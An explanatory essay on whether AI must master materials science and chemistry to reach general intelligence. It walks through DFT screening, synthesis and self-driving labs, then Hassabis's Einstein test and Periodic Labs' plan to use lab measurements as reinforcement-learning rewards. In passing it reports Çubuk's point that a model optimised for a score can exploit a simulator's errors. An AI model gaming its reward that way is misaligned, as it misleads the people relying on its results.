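# Whether AI must master materials science and chemistry to become generally intelligent

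## What is being asked, and how a new material is found

Researchers disagree about whether AI must master the physical sciences, particularly materials science and chemistry, to become generally intelligent. Some think it must, either because discovery is part of what general intelligence means or because a model can become generally intelligent only by learning from experiments. Others see these sciences as early or late applications of general AI, not as prerequisites for it.

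Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and part of the disagreement over whether AGI requires mastering science is about which definition to use.

Ekin Doğuş Çubuk led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind before co-founding Periodic Labs, a start-up that is building AI scientists and laboratories for them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Çubuk argued that language models have become good at logic and mathematics, and that the next frontier is the physics that underlies chemistry and materials. By contrast, King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats science as a good place to apply AI, partly because scientific problems are narrow enough that a system working on one mostly needs the direct scientific context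 and can ignore the rest of the world. King does not doubt that machines can do science, since his group built Adam, a robot that made discoveries in yeast genetics.

Both positions are hard to weigh without knowing what a discovery in this field involves.

### One new material, from proposal to sample

ZrPt₅Si, a compound of zirconium, platinum and silicon, is a convenient example because the attempt to make it succeeded. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or close to it. ZrPt₅Si was one of only three previously unreported compounds that formed in a predicted structure.

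**Propose.** A proposal names a composition (which elements, in what ratio) and a structure (where the atoms sit in the crystal's repeating pattern). Both matter, since diamond and graphite are the same element in different structures. The University of Florida team took its targets from the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database and Alexandria. Each of these databases lists on the order of 100,000 predicted stable compounds. Software can also generate new candidates. The generator in *AI-Assisted Rapid Crystal Structure Generation Towards a Target Local Environment* (2025) produces a thousand in a minute or two on one graphics processor.

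**Calculating stability.** Most candidates would fall apart or never form. Researchers screen them out using density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate quantum calculation of a material's energy and properties. Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* defines a compound's formation energy as its energy minus the energies of the pure elements that went into it, divided by the number of atoms. To be stable, a compound needs a negative formation energy and a lower energy than every mixture of other substances that the same atoms could form.

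Suppose elements A and B have one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and the pure elements count as zero.) The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over. That mixture averages (2 × −400 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −200 meV per atom. If DFT gives −180 for A₃B, the compound lies 20 meV per atom above the mixture and should tend to decompose into it. If DFT gives −230, the compound lies 30 below the mixture and is predicted to be stable. On a plot of energy against composition, the lowest-energy mixtures form a line, called the convex hull, beneath all the other points. The 20 meV in the first case is the compound's "energy above hull".

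ZrPt₅Si was calculated to lie about 42 meV per atom below the hull of its competitors in two of the databases and about 22 meV below in Alexandria. Those margins are small compared with the possible errors. According to Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms*, the calculations describe matter at absolute zero, their precision is limited to several meV, and the approximation they use can add much larger errors in some chemistries. Of the 31 Florida targets that appear in more than one database, 14 lie below the hull in one and above it in another.

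The hull also depends on which compounds are compared. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) took 894 compounds that an earlier project had reported as stable, added more competing compounds, checked whether each crystal would hold together under small vibrations, and repeated the energy comparison with a second version of DFT. After these steps, 109 of the 894 remained.

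A single DFT calculation is cheap. *BatteryMat* (2026) reports that letting the atoms of one battery material settle into position takes between 7 and 1,300 core-hours (one processor core running for one hour), depending mainly on the size of the repeating cell and how much lithium has left the material. *Crystal structure prediction with nuclear quantum and finite-temperature effects* (2026) gives a cloud price of 2.56 yuan an hour for a 24-core machine, so such a calculation would cost roughly ten cents to $20. The expense comes from running many thousands of them. *Matbench Discovery* (2023) notes that DFT has taken up to 45% of the core-hours on Archer2, a British national supercomputer. Researchers therefore run machine-learned estimates first, at around a second or less per structure, and use DFT only on the structures that pass this screening.

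Knowing that a structure is stable doesn't tell researchers how to make the material, so they must **choose a synthesis route**. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes synthesis as a frequent bottleneck because there is no unified theory of how to do it, so researchers rely on trial and error. Models trained on published recipes can now suggest a starting point. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues used one model to pick the starting powders and another to pick the furnace temperature. For Nd₃BTeO₉, the models suggested heating the oxides of neodymium, boron and tellurium at 965 °C.

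Researchers have to make a material before they can measure it. Prein and colleagues mixed their powders for ten minutes and baked them for eight hours, twelve samples at a time. Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles, and the team could not get them out to measure. The Florida group melted pieces of metal together with an electric arc, three to five times for 15 to 30 seconds each, and flipped the sample between melts. They then kept ZrPt₅Si at 1000 °C for a week so that its atoms could move into place.

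**Characterisation** means finding out what the synthesis produced. The main method is X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms and produce a pattern of peaks, which researchers compare with the pattern expected from the predicted structure. The ZrPt₅Si sample was 97% the predicted compound by weight.

Attempts to make ten of the 34 targets either produced a related crystal, in which two or more elements share positions that the prediction had assigned to just one of them, or gave no proof of the predicted order. Heat favours such disorder, but the database predictions are for ordered crystals at absolute zero. The team couldn't tell whether two compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt were ordered, because iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically.

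**Measure the property.** The Florida study stopped at structure, but most searches are for a material with a useful property. For a solid battery electrolyte, researchers measure how well ions move through the sample. Computers can estimate some properties in advance. For heat conduction, *Accelerated Discovery of Ultralow-Thermal-Conductivity Crystals via Structure-to-Property Prediction and Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports about 24 hours per structure with DFT, 16 minutes with a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, and under four milliseconds with a model that predicts conductivity directly from structure. Researchers still have to measure real samples because these have defects, grain boundaries and interfaces, which *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) lists among the features that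 are difficult to represent with DFT.

The result is usually disappointing, so researchers revise the composition, temperature or structure and try again. Doing this by hand is slow. *Infrastructure First* (2026) puts the usual human pace at a few experiments per person per day.

| Stage | Where | Typical time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Computer | A minute or two per thousand candidates | A small fraction of a cent each |
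| Calculate stability | Computer | Under an hour to a day or two each | Ten cents to $20 each |
| Choose a route | Computer and expert | Quick if similar recipes exist | Mostly expert time |
| Make | Laboratory | Eight hours to more than a week | Cheap for common oxides; tens of dollars of platinum for a gram of ZrPt₅Si |
| Characterise | Laboratory, then computer | Minutes to hours for the scan, longer for a disputed fit | Instrument and staff time |
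| Measure the property | Laboratory | Hours to days, depending on the property | Instrument and staff time |
| Revise | Computer or person | Minutes, then another trip through the laboratory | The cost of the next sample |

### Closing the loop, and what changes for molecules

A self-driving laboratory automates the cycle. Software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the result guides the next choice. The best-known example for inorganic powders is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* put its price at $2 million, with three robot arms, eight furnaces and room for up to 200 samples a day. Over five years at full capacity, the equipment would cost about $5 a sample, before powders, power and salaries, but no laboratory runs at full capacity for that long. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps.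 Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the A-Lab halts and messages a graduate student.

Robots make each experiment faster, and choosing experiments well reduces the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found a median sixfold reduction relative to the reference method, equivalent to running ten experiments instead of sixty. The most common reference method was picking experiments at random, so the reduction would presumably be smaller compared with a skilled chemist's choices.

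Molecules go through the same stages, but the difficulty lies at a different one. To make aspirin, for example, a chemist can work backwards from the molecule, see that one bond joins an acetyl group to salicylic acid, and conclude that a known reaction between salicylic acid and acetic anhydride will produce it. This backward planning is called retrosynthesis, and *From Photons to Electrons* (2026) likens it to moving along a map of known compounds and reactions. Inorganic chemists have no comparable map, and even the right compound may not behave as intended, because the size and arrangement of the grains in a solid often dominate how it behaves. Work with liquids is also easier to automate. One system in *Materials Informatics* (2026) uses light to drive a reaction, identifies the product by nuclear magnetic resonance (which reveals a molecule's structure from how its atomic nuclei respond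 in a magnetic field), and passes the result to a controller that sets up the next run.

### Three meanings of "needed"

The claim that AI needs materials science can be about the definition of AGI, how to train it, or the machines it runs on.

If AGI is defined as a system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, and some capable humans discover materials, then a system that could never do so arguably isn't AGI. Discovery would then be a *necessary capability*, something a system must be able to do to count as AGI, whether or not anyone trained it on that task. Similarly, someone fluent in English must be able to read an English bus timetable, though hardly anyone learns the language from timetables.

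The training claim is about a step that must happen before anyone can build AGI. It does not require the finished AGI to be able to perform that step.

Experiments might be such a step because they could provide the score for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is adjusted to score higher. Liam Fedus co-created ChatGPT at OpenAI and co-founded Periodic Labs with Çubuk. In a joint interview with Çubuk on the podcast of the investment firm a16z, re-run by The Cognitive Revolution, Fedus said that the early ChatGPT learned from a score based on human preferences, which did not show whether the mathematics was right. Developers then moved towards verifiable rewards, which are scores from an objective check. For example, a program can confirm that the answer to 2 plus 2 is 4. Periodic Labs wants the score to come from the laboratory, and Çubuk argues that a measured property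 is hard for a model to game.

That seems right for something like the temperature at which a material starts to superconduct. It is less clear for whether a sample is the predicted compound, given the trouble with iron and cobalt. Getting the score is also slow. ZrPt₅Si needed a week in a furnace, while a software test can finish in seconds.

The hardware claim starts from the fact that AGI will run on chips. *Material Discovery Bench*, Discovered Materials' test of how well language models find new semiconductor materials, gives an example of a chip design that needs a new material. Stacking memory directly on top of logic could cut the energy that AI chips use to move each bit by a factor of 10 to 100, but the insulating layers conduct heat too poorly to keep the stack cool. If AGI required such chips, someone would first have to find a better insulator. But human chemists could do that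 with narrow software, and the resulting AGI might have no talent for chemistry.

A claim about what is necessary also differs from a claim about what is sufficient. Flour is necessary for bread but not sufficient, because the baker also needs water and an oven. A key is sufficient to open a front door, but it isn't necessary if someone inside can open it. Skill in one science is not sufficient for general intelligence. In the 1960s and 1970s, a Stanford program called DENDRAL worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements at an expert level, as King recounts, but it could do nothing else.

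Periodic Labs used the same terms in its launch statement, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025): "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient." The point is that creating new knowledge also requires contact with experiment. One can accept this and still think that AGI will come before the laboratories, because it doesn't imply that intelligence requires discovery.

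## The view that an AGI must be able to make scientific discoveries

Demis Hassabis thinks an AGI must be able to make scientific discoveries. He co-founded Google DeepMind, ran it until late 2026 and is now its chair. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AGI is a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess". Humans worked out relativity, so a system that could never do anything similar would lack one of these abilities.

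Discovery is worth singling out from other human abilities because a model can't have seen the answer to a question that nobody has answered yet. By contrast, a model that has read most of what people have written may answer an exam question because it has seen the answer, or something close to it. A discoverer must also notice that something is odd, decide that it matters, explain it and find a way to check the explanation. Hassabis has made a similar point about the board game Go, asking whether a system could have invented the game, as well as beating the best players as DeepMind's software did.

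### A test with a changing cutoff date

Hassabis proposed in New Delhi training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said.

He described the test differently at Google's I/O conference in May 2026, where he put the cutoff before 1905 and made the target special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. He said current systems "clearly can't" do it, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*. *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, discusses a version with a 1901 cutoff.

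The cutoff date makes a big difference. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, which holds that nobody inside a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read both and would mainly have to find the right mathematics. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have to give up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone, but it would have more experimental evidence to work from, because the Michelson–Morley experiment had already failed to find any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light.

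Hassabis's New Delhi remark also makes passing the test sufficient for AGI, but leaves open whether a system that fails could still be AGI. At MIT in December 2026, he went further and made discovery a necessary capability. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said today's models lack both consistency, since they still fail at some basic problems, and the originality to propose something like the Riemann hypothesis.

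A more formal protocol, called the Einstein Test, is meant to make the idea fair. Experts choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, so the developers can't tune a system to reproduce it. The experts assemble what people knew beforehand and explain the open problems of the day, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. People do all the laboratory work. The AI can ask for experimental results, and a human team supplies them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. If not, the AI can design another experiment, which the team must get done. The AI passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

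### Attempts to run it

Nobody seems to have run that protocol in full, but several groups have built models with only old knowledge. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* feature about them. One independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on material from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. He also gave it the thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model mostly failed, imitating the way physicists of the time wrote without seeming to understand the physics.

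This is weak evidence about AI in general. Far less text survives from before 1900 than a modern model trains on, so Machina Mirabilis may have failed because it was a poor model.

A success would also be hard to interpret. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine trained on English texts published before 1931 to see whether it could anticipate later science. 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because old documents can carry the wrong date and digitisation mixes in later text. If such a model produced relativity, someone would have to rule out that the theory was in its training texts.

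Other researchers test a modern model on historical cases with the names disguised. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter model on five cases, three historical and two invented. In each case, the model had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when meaningless labels replaced every name.

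One of the historical cases comes from materials science. In 1984 Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported an alloy whose diffraction pattern had a symmetry that no ordinary crystal can have. They had found the first quasicrystal, though Linus Pauling insisted that it was ordinary crystals grown together. The model chose the correct explanation 12 times out of 12 with the names and 6 times out of 12 without them. For relativity, Hassabis's own example, it scored 12 out of 12 either way. Removing the names did not disguise that case, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. The model was also small by current standards, and choosing between two explanations is much easier than inventing one.

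*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly turns landmark discoveries into puzzles that omit the field's vocabulary. Invented physics may be a better way to rule out recall, since a model can't have memorized the history of a world that never existed. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) breaks the path from observations to theory into four steps and scores each separately.

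Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues showed many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws, to an AI model for orbital mechanics. 张 reports that the model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and that every one was wrong. The model specialized in orbits, so it isn't clear how far this result applies to the best general models.

### Whether invention is a separate kind of reasoning

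Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail even a perfectly run test. He starts from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction.

Suppose copper salts turn a flame green (a rule), a certain powder contains copper (a case), and the powder turns a flame green (a result). Deduction means inferring the result from the rule and the case. Induction means inferring the rule from many cases and results. Abduction means guessing from the green flame that the powder contains copper. The guess may be wrong, since barium also turns flames green. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising observation as abduction.

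He argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because there was almost nothing in the data to learn from. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce, since Newton's theory worked extremely well. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all objects fall at the same rate. The one known discrepancy was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan.

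Deduction can't explain it either, since deduction works out what follows from a set of axioms and Einstein had to find the axioms. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even avoid Einstein's worst mistake. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to correct this.

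That leaves the assumptions, above all the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, exactly as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that this was gravity, not just something that resembled it.

According to The Decoder, Zahavy thinks language models can manage ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits the symptoms, but can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He thinks Einstein did this by imagining physical sensations, and that a model that has only read text has none to draw on. His remedy is a world model, a simulated environment in which an AI can act and see what happens.

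The point about induction convincingly explains why data alone did not lead to general relativity. It is less convincing as a limit on AI, because it concerns the signal that trains a model, and a trained model can do things it was not directly trained to do. Zahavy himself says that an AI could plausibly notice the clash between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time, the problem that special relativity solved. His evidence that Einstein needed imagined sensations comes largely from Einstein's own descriptions of how he thought.

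If Zahavy is right, the 1911 version of Hassabis's test is flawed because the equivalence principle was already in print, so a model could perhaps pass without making the leap Zahavy considers essential. Zahavy's remedy is a simulator, which a company can build without a chemistry laboratory.

### Whether science is enough for AGI, or required for it

Some defenders of start-ups like Periodic Labs argue instead that science is so broad that any AI able to do it would essentially be AGI. Angelou, Tilli and colleagues made an early version of this argument at AI Safety Camp in 2023. They wrote that producing new science "requires the mastery of a series of cognitive abilities", so models that learn to do it are likely to become powerful in other ways.

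This would make the ability to do science sufficient for AGI, but not necessary. To show that AGI requires science, one needs either a definition of AGI that includes research or a forecast that science will be among the last abilities AI acquires, so that a system without it will still fall short in some way. The forecast is a problem for anyone who sees automated science as a step toward AGI, because if an AI that can do science is already an AGI, nobody can automate science first and then use it to build one.

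The claim that science is sufficient for general intelligence also depends on what "doing science" means. DENDRAL and King's robot Adam both did science of a kind, and neither was close to general. For the argument to work, the AI must be able to choose worthwhile questions in any field and handle whatever problems arise. Such a system would probably be an AGI, but mostly because this definition of doing science already includes generality.

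### Most people never discover anything

Nearly everyone would fail Hassabis's test. Many other physicists had access to the same journals as Einstein in 1911, and we don't say they lacked general intelligence.

Hassabis can reply that he is comparing AI with the range of what human brains can do, which includes Einstein's work, and not with any particular person. This is consistent, but it sets a far higher standard than matching capable humans. If AGI requires only the lower standard, failing to discover relativity is very weak evidence that a system isn't AGI.

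A more moderate version of the view, which takes ordinary research as its standard, seems right. Capable people can usually learn to do some original research with a few years of training and a supervisor. The Florida group that made ZrPt₅Si was doing the normal work of a university laboratory. An AI that could never learn to plan and interpret such a project would fall short of capable humans in an important area. Discovery in materials science is therefore a necessary capability in the weak sense that an AGI must be able to learn it.

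### Relativity needed no laboratory

Relativity is an odd example of why AI would need the physical sciences, since Einstein worked it out without doing experiments. It also differs in kind from most discoveries in materials science. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three categories: new solutions or capabilities, such as the transistor; new equations or laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion; and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. The paper gives AI examples for the first two categories and puts a question mark in the third. It describes the ability to pose the right questions as the critical missing skill.

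A new crystal usually belongs in the first category. Shalyt and colleagues cite GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for predicting stable crystals, as an example of accurate prediction without explicit laws. Anyone who uses Hassabis's standard to argue that AGI needs materials science therefore faces a dilemma. If finding a crystal meets the standard, narrow software already does part of the work, and the achievement is little evidence of general intelligence. But if the standard requires a new framework, hardly any materials scientist has met it.

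The best reply is that some conceptual leaps start in the laboratory. Quasicrystals forced scientists to change their idea of what a crystal is, and nobody would have taken them seriously without the diffraction pattern. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) opens with Max Planck, who in 1900 faced a failure that classical physics could not explain. His work on the radiation from hot objects led to quantum theory, but he was a theorist and relied on other people's careful measurements. His example shows that some discoveries need experiments, but humans could run those experiments for an AI.

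### AI has made mathematical discoveries without experiments

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence that an AI can make important discoveries without a laboratory.

In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about half a century, in three pages, according to *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The conjecture states that if a network of points and lines stays as connected as before no matter which single line is removed, it has a set of loops that covers each line exactly twice.

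VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

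None of these results meets Hassabis's demand for original conjectures, because humans had posed all three questions. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Häggström (2026) criticizes this response in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Less than a week after news of the proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That may be fair to his colleague, but it isn't fair to Hassabis, who was already asking in January 2025 for systems that invent conjectures rather than only prove existing ones.

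The distinction between answering questions and inventing ideas is not sharp, however. 张 reports that Mullainathan told *Nature* the Erdős result was a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. He also thought the AI had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and had not made a leap like Einstein's.

Software has also been producing conjectures for a long time. Shalyt and colleagues list Graffiti, which did so in graph theory, and the Ramanujan Machine, which does so in number theory. But Hassabis wants a conjecture as important as Riemann's, and importance is hard to test for. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing and set it aside, and mathematicians took decades to see how much depended on it, so we might not recognize an equally deep conjecture if an AI proposed one this year.

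Physics may soon provide a better test. Over the same ten days in November, AI systems also helped produce a candidate framework for quantising gravity, which VentureBeat lists beside the Riemann proof. If the framework holds up, it could replace the question mark in Shalyt and colleagues' third category. A proof checker can confirm that its mathematics is consistent, but physicists would still need observations to find out whether nature behaves that way. Hassabis expects AI to break through first in fields like mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, while the physical sciences still have to wait for experiments.

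## The view that AI must learn from physical experiments

Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, the founders of Periodic Labs, think a model can't become a good scientist by reading and reasoning alone, and must also run experiments and learn from the results. Their argument is about how AI learns, while Hassabis's requirement is about what a finished AGI can do.

### Why reading is not enough

The supply of human writing is limited. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that AI developers had already used, or would soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model. Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and David Silver, his former student, worked on DeepMind's Go-playing programs.

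Fedus and Çubuk worry more that text is the wrong data than that it will run out. In their joint interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Fedus accepted that models still improve predictably with scale. But researchers usually measure that improvement on data similar to the training data. Çubuk said that performance on unfamiliar tasks also follows a power law, but sometimes improves so slowly that the gain is useless.

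A power law here means that the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the amount of training data and a is a constant that depends on the task. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.3 for a familiar task and 0.03 for an unfamiliar one. Ten times as much data halves the error on the familiar task but cuts it by only about 7% on the unfamiliar one, where halving it takes roughly ten billion times as much data. Çubuk concludes that developers should collect training data as close as possible to the task they care about. Fedus gives the example of a coding model that keeps getting better at code. In his view, it might help a cancer researcher with data analysis, but it won't go on to cure cancer.

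The founders consider published experiments poor data for materials science. One of their engineers collected published values of a single property and found that they spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values could reproduce the spread but would be no closer to the true value.

Authors also leave out details. Fedus told Brendan Foody on the podcast The Frontier that the words "we synthesised this material" can hide a million choices, according to a summary in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Periodic Labs wants a record of the hypothesis, procedure and result for every experiment. Its scientists disliked wearing GoPro cameras, so they now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

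Failed experiments are rarely published. Suppose chemists try a recipe 50 times at 800 °C and get the material five times, then try it five times at 1000 °C and succeed every time. If they publish only the successes, a model trained on the published results will have five successes at each temperature and no way to learn that the recipe works ten times as often at 1000 °C.

Better record-keeping could fix much of this, but Fedus thinks AI would need experiments even if the records were perfect. He imagines a superintelligence that has surveyed all human knowledge, thrown out the inconsistent parts and run simulations. It would still have several hypotheses that fit everything it knows, and would need an experiment to choose between them. For example, nobody could tell from the X-ray patterns alone whether the Florida group's compounds of aluminium, iron and cobalt were ordered. Neutron scattering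 might settle it, because iron and cobalt scatter neutrons quite differently.

Çubuk goes further, guessing in Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* that an undiscovered law, comparable to the laws of thermodynamics, governs how hard it is to discover things outside one's training data. He offers no derivation. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that a person shut in a room with no chance to iterate wouldn't discover anything important. Einstein's work on relativity suggests this is too strong.

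### Using an experiment as the score

Fedus said of Periodic Labs' approach, "Nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment." The company wants to use laboratory results as feedback in training, as developers use software tests when training coding models with RL.

The company's main goal is a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance below some temperature. The model reads the relevant papers, simulates some candidates and writes a recipe. Robots or people then mix and heat the powders, and the recipe's score is the measured temperature at which the resistance disappears. If one recipe gives 40 kelvin and another gives 60, training shifts the model towards the reasoning and choices that led to the second. The company will know if it has beaten the record at ordinary pressure, which is about 135 kelvin.

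Most new compounds probably won't superconduct at any temperature the laboratory tests. They would all score zero, and a model can't learn which choices were better from identical scores. The company would presumably have to reward partial success too, such as making the intended compound. Çubuk told Latitude Media that the choice of score is an empirical question. Besides temperature, he is interested in how strong a magnetic field the superconductor can withstand and whether it is ductile enough to be made into devices.

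Çubuk is more definite about preferring measurements to simulations. A model optimized to score well can exploit a simulator's mistakes, and he says this can happen even with DFT. The model might find crystals that look excellent only because the calculation is wrong.

A model can also use experimental results without retraining. It reads the last measurement, compares it with the literature and adjusts the next recipe, as a chemist would. Çubuk describes Periodic's loop partly in these terms, and Silver and Sutton count both this and retraining as learning from experience. The difference matters for whether AGI needs laboratories, because a laboratory helps to build an AI only if its results change the model itself, and is otherwise a tool for an AI that already exists.

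### What 10,000 attempts would cost

Suppose a software test takes one second on one processor, while an experiment takes eight hours and costs $300. These illustrative figures leave out the cost of running the model that makes the attempts.

| | Software test | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 second, far less than a cent | 8 hours, $300 |
| 10,000 checks, one at a time | 2 hours 47 minutes | 9 years |
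| 10,000 checks, 100 at a time | 100 seconds | 33 days |
| Total cost of checking | A few cents | $3 million |

Running experiments in parallel saves time but not money. It also gives the model fewer chances to adjust, because it needs the scores from one batch before it can improve the next. With 100 furnaces, the work takes 33 days and the model gets 100 chances, while 1,000 furnaces cut the time to just over three days but leave only ten chances.

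Reinforcement learning can also take far more than 10,000 attempts. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. A hundred million experiments at $300 each would cost $30 billion. The A-Lab would take almost 1,400 years to make that many samples at its maximum rate of 200 a day.

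Marginal Revolution is optimistic that an automated laboratory will give quick feedback, noting that DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in nine hours. But a program can play chess against itself as fast as its processors allow, and nobody can speed up a furnace in the same way. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, and biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

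Periodic Labs therefore can't simply copy AlphaProof, but it has several ways to reduce the number of experiments it needs. Fedus said in No Priors' *AI for Atoms* (2026) that the company starts from open models trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its models need relatively little data to learn a new area of chemistry. Specialised neural networks can supply some of the scores, and the company uses laboratory results to correct simulators where they are wrong.

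A model can also learn more from an experiment than a single score would suggest. Periodic's launch statement says one experiment can produce gigabytes of data, and Çubuk says even three numbers can confirm or refute a large set of simulations.

Fedus said on the No Priors podcast that Periodic's main capital cost is computing, and that the physical equipment sometimes costs less. This suggests that Periodic plans far fewer than a hundred million experiments, and that its models will do most of their practice on computers.

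### Experience outside the laboratory

Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that if human experts score an AI's ideas before they are tried, the AI can't learn to prefer an idea that the experts underrate. They say it needs "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of its actions. As an example, they imagine an AI trained on the human thought of 300 years ago. It might have reasoned about a physical problem in Newton's terms, and would have needed to interact with the world to get beyond them.

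Silver and Sutton's argument resembles that of Periodic Labs, but they count much more as experience. Their examples of grounded rewards include exam results for a language tutor, a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant, and profit. AlphaProof, their leading example of the new approach, learned from a proof checker. Even for an AI that looks for stronger materials, they suggest taking the score from a materials simulator. Sutton has since said, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that a machine that learns from experience "could live entirely on the internet", for example by getting better at routing data.

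Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Science* that AI must work in laboratories, where it would read raw signals from instruments, reason about them, carry out the next experiment and revise its hypotheses. They say systems that only reason eventually stop improving because they can't test their ideas. They think robotic laboratories such as the A-Lab can test ideas but reason too little, because they respond to failure by adjusting settings when they may need a new hypothesis. They would count a system as autonomous only if it completed several full cycles over a long period with minimal human help.

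Their paper is a proposal and does not measure how much a model improves by experimenting. Its thesis is also about autonomous discovery in the life and chemical sciences. An AI could fall short at such discovery and still match people at most other work.

Hassabis does connect physical understanding to AGI. At the Cannes Lions festival in June 2026, Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked him whether text-based models that may soon improve themselves can lead to AGI, or whether it still requires models that also handle images, sound and video. Hassabis answered that a "full AGI system" must also "understand the physical world around you" (Semafor, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent*, 2026). He had just been talking about Google's video models, and his examples were robots and assistants on smart glasses. Nothing in that answer implies that a model must do chemistry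 experiments. In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) interprets the point as being about training on the pictures and sounds that people have made.

Learning everyday physics is quite different from learning laboratory chemistry. A model can learn from video that a dropped cup falls and may break, and a robot can learn about weight and friction by handling objects. Neither will learn in these ways whether neodymium, boron and tellurium oxides combine at 965 °C. Two grey powders can look the same on camera but have completely different crystal structures. An AI might therefore understand kitchens and streets very well while knowing only textbook chemistry.

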